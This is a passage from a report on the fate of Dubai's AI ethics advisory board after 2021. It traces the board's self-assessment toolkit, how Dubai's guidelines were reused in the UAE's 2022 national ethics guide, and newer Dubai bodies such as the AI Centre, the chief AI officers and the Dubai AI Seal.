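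An average is also a poor guide to the projects that matter most. Many of the 13 projects concern equipment, such as a controller for gas turbines and a system that finds leaks in water pipes. Another detects tampering, presumably with meters, and a mistake could lead to a false accusation against a customer. If the other twelve projects averaged 93%, the tampering system could have scored as low as 53% without changing the overall figure.

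Eight of the 13 projects came from the authority's innovation division. Bin Haidar, who represented the authority on the board, was its executive vice president for innovation. His seat may have encouraged the authority to use the tool, but the roads authority adopted it earlier and more fully without a named seat.

These figures don't support the case for giving suppliers seats on the board, since every recorded assessment was by a government body or with the AI Lab. IBM, Microsoft and Google may have applied the guidelines to their own products, but Smart Dubai never reported that they did. Song's case study for the ITU covers policies as late as 2022, but it repeats the 2020 figures for the roads authority and the AI Lab and adds no private company.

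## What became of the board after 2021

The board's last known meeting took place in 2021, the same year Smart Dubai became part of the Dubai Digital Authority. In its 2021 article on safe and fair AI, Digital Dubai still wrote that the board brought in local and global stakeholders "to inform our direction".

Fadi Salem's speaker profile for the World Government Summit in February 2023 lists a seat on the authority's "Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board". Salem had joined the ethics board in 2019, so this is probably the same board, with "ethics" left out of the name. He may have listed the seat even if the board no longer met.

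The other trace is Song's case study for the UN initiative United for Smart Sustainable Cities, published in 2024 with web sources last accessed on 6 April 2023. Song writes in the present tense that the board "plays a critical role in overseeing the deployment of ethical AI". Song's only source for the board is the announcement of its first meeting, four years earlier.

Song was well placed to find something newer. Song worked for the Dubai Digital Authority, and Okan Geray, a board member who chaired the UN initiative, reviewed the study. The study lists five people as discussion partners or interviewees: the authority's strategy director, its product manager for AI ethics, Al Nasser, Geray and Andrew Collinge. All five worked for the authority or its data arm. The study lists nobody from the roads authority, which had used the toolkit most, or from any of the companies on the board.

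The study gives no example of the board changing a policy or stopping a project. The board's own chair could have told Song about one, and a study meant to offer lessons to other cities would have been a natural place to report it. The study's praise is therefore weak evidence that the board mattered, and the lack of an example is slight evidence that it didn't.

There seems to be no public announcement that the board met again, was renewed or was dissolved. It may have lapsed without anyone deciding to close it, or its members may have kept meeting in private.

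### The plans of 2020 and 2021

In the board's last active years, Smart Dubai and then Digital Dubai announced practical tools for developers, a survey of AI use, a training course and three trials of AI assurance.

The survey has the clearest result, since it probably led to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Impact in Dubai* (2023), which Salem co-wrote. According to the Dubai Media Office's *MBRSG launches major report* (2023), the researchers sent three surveys to hundreds of government bodies and companies and collected data between 2021 and 2023. The school, subject and starting date match the 2021 plan, but Digital Dubai had named the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence as a partner, and the published study lists Microsoft instead. Al Nasser spoke for Digital Dubai when the study came out, but the announcement does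 not mention the board.

Zawya's *MBRSG launches major report on advancing AI impact on the digital economy* lists the report's main findings. Chatbots were the most common use of AI in Dubai's government, and most of the government bodies that responded were considering or already introducing generative AI. Their main concern about it was ethics, followed by data quality and legal questions. Yet AI ethics management systems were "still not universally adopted". That phrase is too vague to show how many departments had them, but it fits poorly with Song's claim, from about the same time, that Dubai's principles had achieved "widespread adoption".

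The training course may also have gone ahead in a different form. Channel Post MEA's *MBRSG signs a MoU with IEEE SA to advance ethical AI application* describes a course that Salem's school and the IEEE's standards association first ran in May 2023, with contributions from Digital Dubai. Twenty-five people from 12 government and private bodies completed it as a step towards becoming authorised assessors under the IEEE's AI ethics scheme. The school offered the course again that October for 14,680 dirhams (about $4,000), according to its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics in the Age of Generative AI*. By May 2025 the school was running the programme with the federal AI Office (Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, 2025).

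None of these announcements connects the course to the board's 2021 meeting. Digital Dubai had planned to teach officials to think about the risks of their own projects, whereas the IEEE course trains people to assess other people's systems. Dubai arguably needed assessors more, because nobody was checking the self-assessment scores.

The assurance trials would have addressed that gap directly. Digital Dubai expected audits to become more common after the European Commission proposed heavier regulation of AI in 2021, and it wanted to gauge demand for assurance in Dubai. No results from the trials seem to be public. Song cites the article that announced the trials but doesn't discuss them, so they had probably produced little to report by April 2023.

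The developer tools are the hardest to trace. Digital Dubai's 2021 article mentions no purchase following the 18 proposals, and Song's non-exhaustive list of policies that support the principles includes no such tool. The list does include a 2022 framework on synthetic data, artificial records that developers can use in place of records of real people. This could help with privacy, but Song does not connect it to the 2020 request.

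### Dubai's text in the national guide

While these plans moved slowly, much of Dubai's text reached a national audience. Song writes that the federal AI Office produced its December 2022 ethics guide in collaboration with Dubai's AI Lab and with reference to Dubai's guidelines. The guide names no Dubai source, even in its long bibliography, but its wording leaves little doubt that it drew on Dubai's text. Smart Dubai's toolkit page opens by calling AI's potential "incredibly exciting" and a discussion of its ethics "urgently needed". The federal guide opens with nearly the same two sentences, without the word "urgently".

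The table compares Dubai's twelve statements with the UAE Government's guide.

| Dubai's statement | Counterpart in the 2022 guide |
|---|---|
| Fair, accountable, transparent and explainable systems (four statements) | The first four principles, almost word for word |
| Safe, secure and under human control | A heading in the chapter on robustness, almost word for word |
| No ability to hurt, destroy or deceive humans autonomously | Another heading in that chapter, almost word for word |
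| Human values and benefit to society | The sixth principle, almost word for word |
| Respect for privacy | The eighth principle, almost word for word |
| Benefits shared by all of society | Looser: advice under fairness that benefits be accessible to all |
| Human values, freedom and dignity | Looser: advice on human rights, the rule of law and society's values |
| Governance as a global effort | No separate statement, but a call for nations to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons |
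| A plan for increasingly intelligent systems | None |

Eight of the twelve statements therefore remain nearly unchanged. The federal office also added detailed advice on several of them. In the privacy chapter, it recommends impact assessments, training models with as little personal data as possible, and letting people withdraw their consent. In the robustness chapter, it advises operators to test systems in unexpected situations, prepare a fallback plan and guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a system's training data.

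Other additions go beyond Dubai's twelve statements. The guide recommends explicit consent before an AI system nudges people towards a choice, with extra protection for children. In a chapter on sustainability, it also recommends that developers weigh a model's performance against its energy use.

The guide's stated scope covers only systems that make or inform significant decisions, but a later passage advises operators to consider an appeals procedure for non-significant decisions. An organisation that took the scope literally would never apply that advice.

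The federal office also reused the self-assessment tool. The introduction to the UAE AI Office's version is almost identical to Dubai's, including the statement that nobody will audit or check the results. Dubai's licence allows reuse with credit to Digital Dubai, but the federal licence note lists only the AI Office as owner. If the AI Lab was a partner in the work, as Song writes, Digital Dubai presumably had no objection.

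The guide extended Dubai's text to all seven emirates, but it is poor evidence of the board's influence because the parts of that text it matches most closely are principles that Smart Dubai published before the board met. Board members could have contributed to the newer chapters, although neither the guide nor Song credits them.

### Who does comparable work now

Several newer bodies and policies cover parts of the same ground. No announcement appears to describe any of them as the board's successor.

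The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence opened in June 2023. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai AI Centre*, four public bodies oversee it, including the Dubai Digital Authority, and its work includes developing AI legislation. Legislation could eventually affect companies far more than voluntary advice, but the Centre spent its first year mainly getting departments to use AI. Its *DCAI Impact Report* (2024) counts 72 approved pilot projects from an eight-week programme with 28 companies. The report describes no ethical review of the pilots and mentions neither the board nor the toolkit.

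A board that met twice a year also could not have examined every pilot. Departments had assessed 18 projects in the toolkit's first thirteen months, and the Centre approved four times as many in one programme.

The Centre runs the AI Majlis, a forum in which 33 government entities compare their experience. It resembles the dialogue that Smart Dubai wanted from its board, but the Centre describes it as a forum for government and does not mention seats for companies, lawyers or academics.

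In 2024 Dubai also introduced chief AI officers, one for each government entity. They work inside the departments that choose AI systems, so they could do more than an outside adviser to prevent a bad project, for example by requiring a self-assessment before any system goes into service. But the Centre describes their job as leading AI strategies and improving performance, and mentions no duty to review ethics. The main result it reports for them is more than 100 ideas for government services.

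Dubai's AI Policy for Government Entities followed in April 2025. The Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025) describes it as a single governance framework for all departments, which is close to what Smart Dubai had hoped to achieve with voluntary guidance. The announcement lists the policy's principles as explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. Explainability was in the 2019 toolkit, and human-centricity is close to the toolkit's statements on human values. Fairness and accountability are not on the list, though they may be in the policy itself. The full text does not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether departments must comply or what happens if they don't.

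In 2025, Al Nasser, the ethics board's chair, became vice chairman of the Data and Statistics Committee, which has firmer powers than the board. Middle East AI News' *Dubai forms new government data & statistics committee* (2025) reports that Dubai's Executive Council created the committee by formal resolution. The committee enforces a data management framework, and government entities must comply with its requests for data and reports.

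If a department used outdated records to train a system that allocates housing grants, the committee could demand information about the records, but it has no announced power to rule on whether the system treats applicants fairly. The resolution also replaced a 2008 decision on a committee for coordinating statistics, so the new committee's predecessor was that body rather than the board.

The Dubai AI Seal, a certificate for AI companies, may matter more to suppliers than any of these bodies. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Seal Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*, companies will need the Seal to take part in future government-led AI projects. IBM was among the first to receive the highest grade. In October 2025 the emirate's finance department urged government entities to use certified suppliers, as the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance calls on government entities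 to contract AI certified suppliers* reported. A company without the Seal could therefore lose business, a risk that did not come with ignoring the 2019 toolkit. But certifying a company cannot establish that a particular system is fair when a department trains it on its own data.

### Whether the toolkit is still in use

Digital Dubai, Smart Dubai's successor, does not seem to have withdrawn the toolkit, which never had the force of law. The main page was online in April 2024 and the self-assessment page in May 2024, when Digital Dubai still called the guidelines "recommended instead of compulsory". It is unclear whether both pages have stayed online since. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies still listed Dubai's principles in December 2026, but the listing doesn't show that departments use them.

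In its *ISO 42001 AI policy* (2024), the emirate's culture agency, Dubai Culture, undertakes to follow "the AI Ethics Guidelines". This may be a sign that Dubai's guidelines are in use, but the agency doesn't specify whether it means those or the federal ones. The Arabic version of the commitment doesn't mention the guidelines and refers to cybersecurity policies instead.

Dubai's newer commitments refer to other documents. The director of the Dubai Centre for AI said the emirate would abide by a federal AI charter with 12 principles, according to Zawya's *Dubai leads the charge in AI ethics and data governance*. In April 2026 Digital Dubai published its own framework for planning AI across government. The Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption* mentions the need to follow ethical and regulatory frameworks but does not name the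 toolkit.

The 2026 framework also sorts systems differently from the toolkit, which sorted them by how much a decision could affect someone. The new categories depend on whether a system serves staff or the public, and whether it acts as an agent or retrieves information. An agent that books appointments and one that rejects grant applications could therefore fall into the same category, although a mistake by the second would do much more harm.

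Officials still seem to need practical advice. *Senior managers in Dubai government use GenAI tools weekly* (Middle East AI News, 2025) describes a survey of more than 2,400 Dubai government employees and interviews with chief AI officers. The research found that 64% of senior managers used generative AI at least weekly, but many departments lacked training and ethical guidance.
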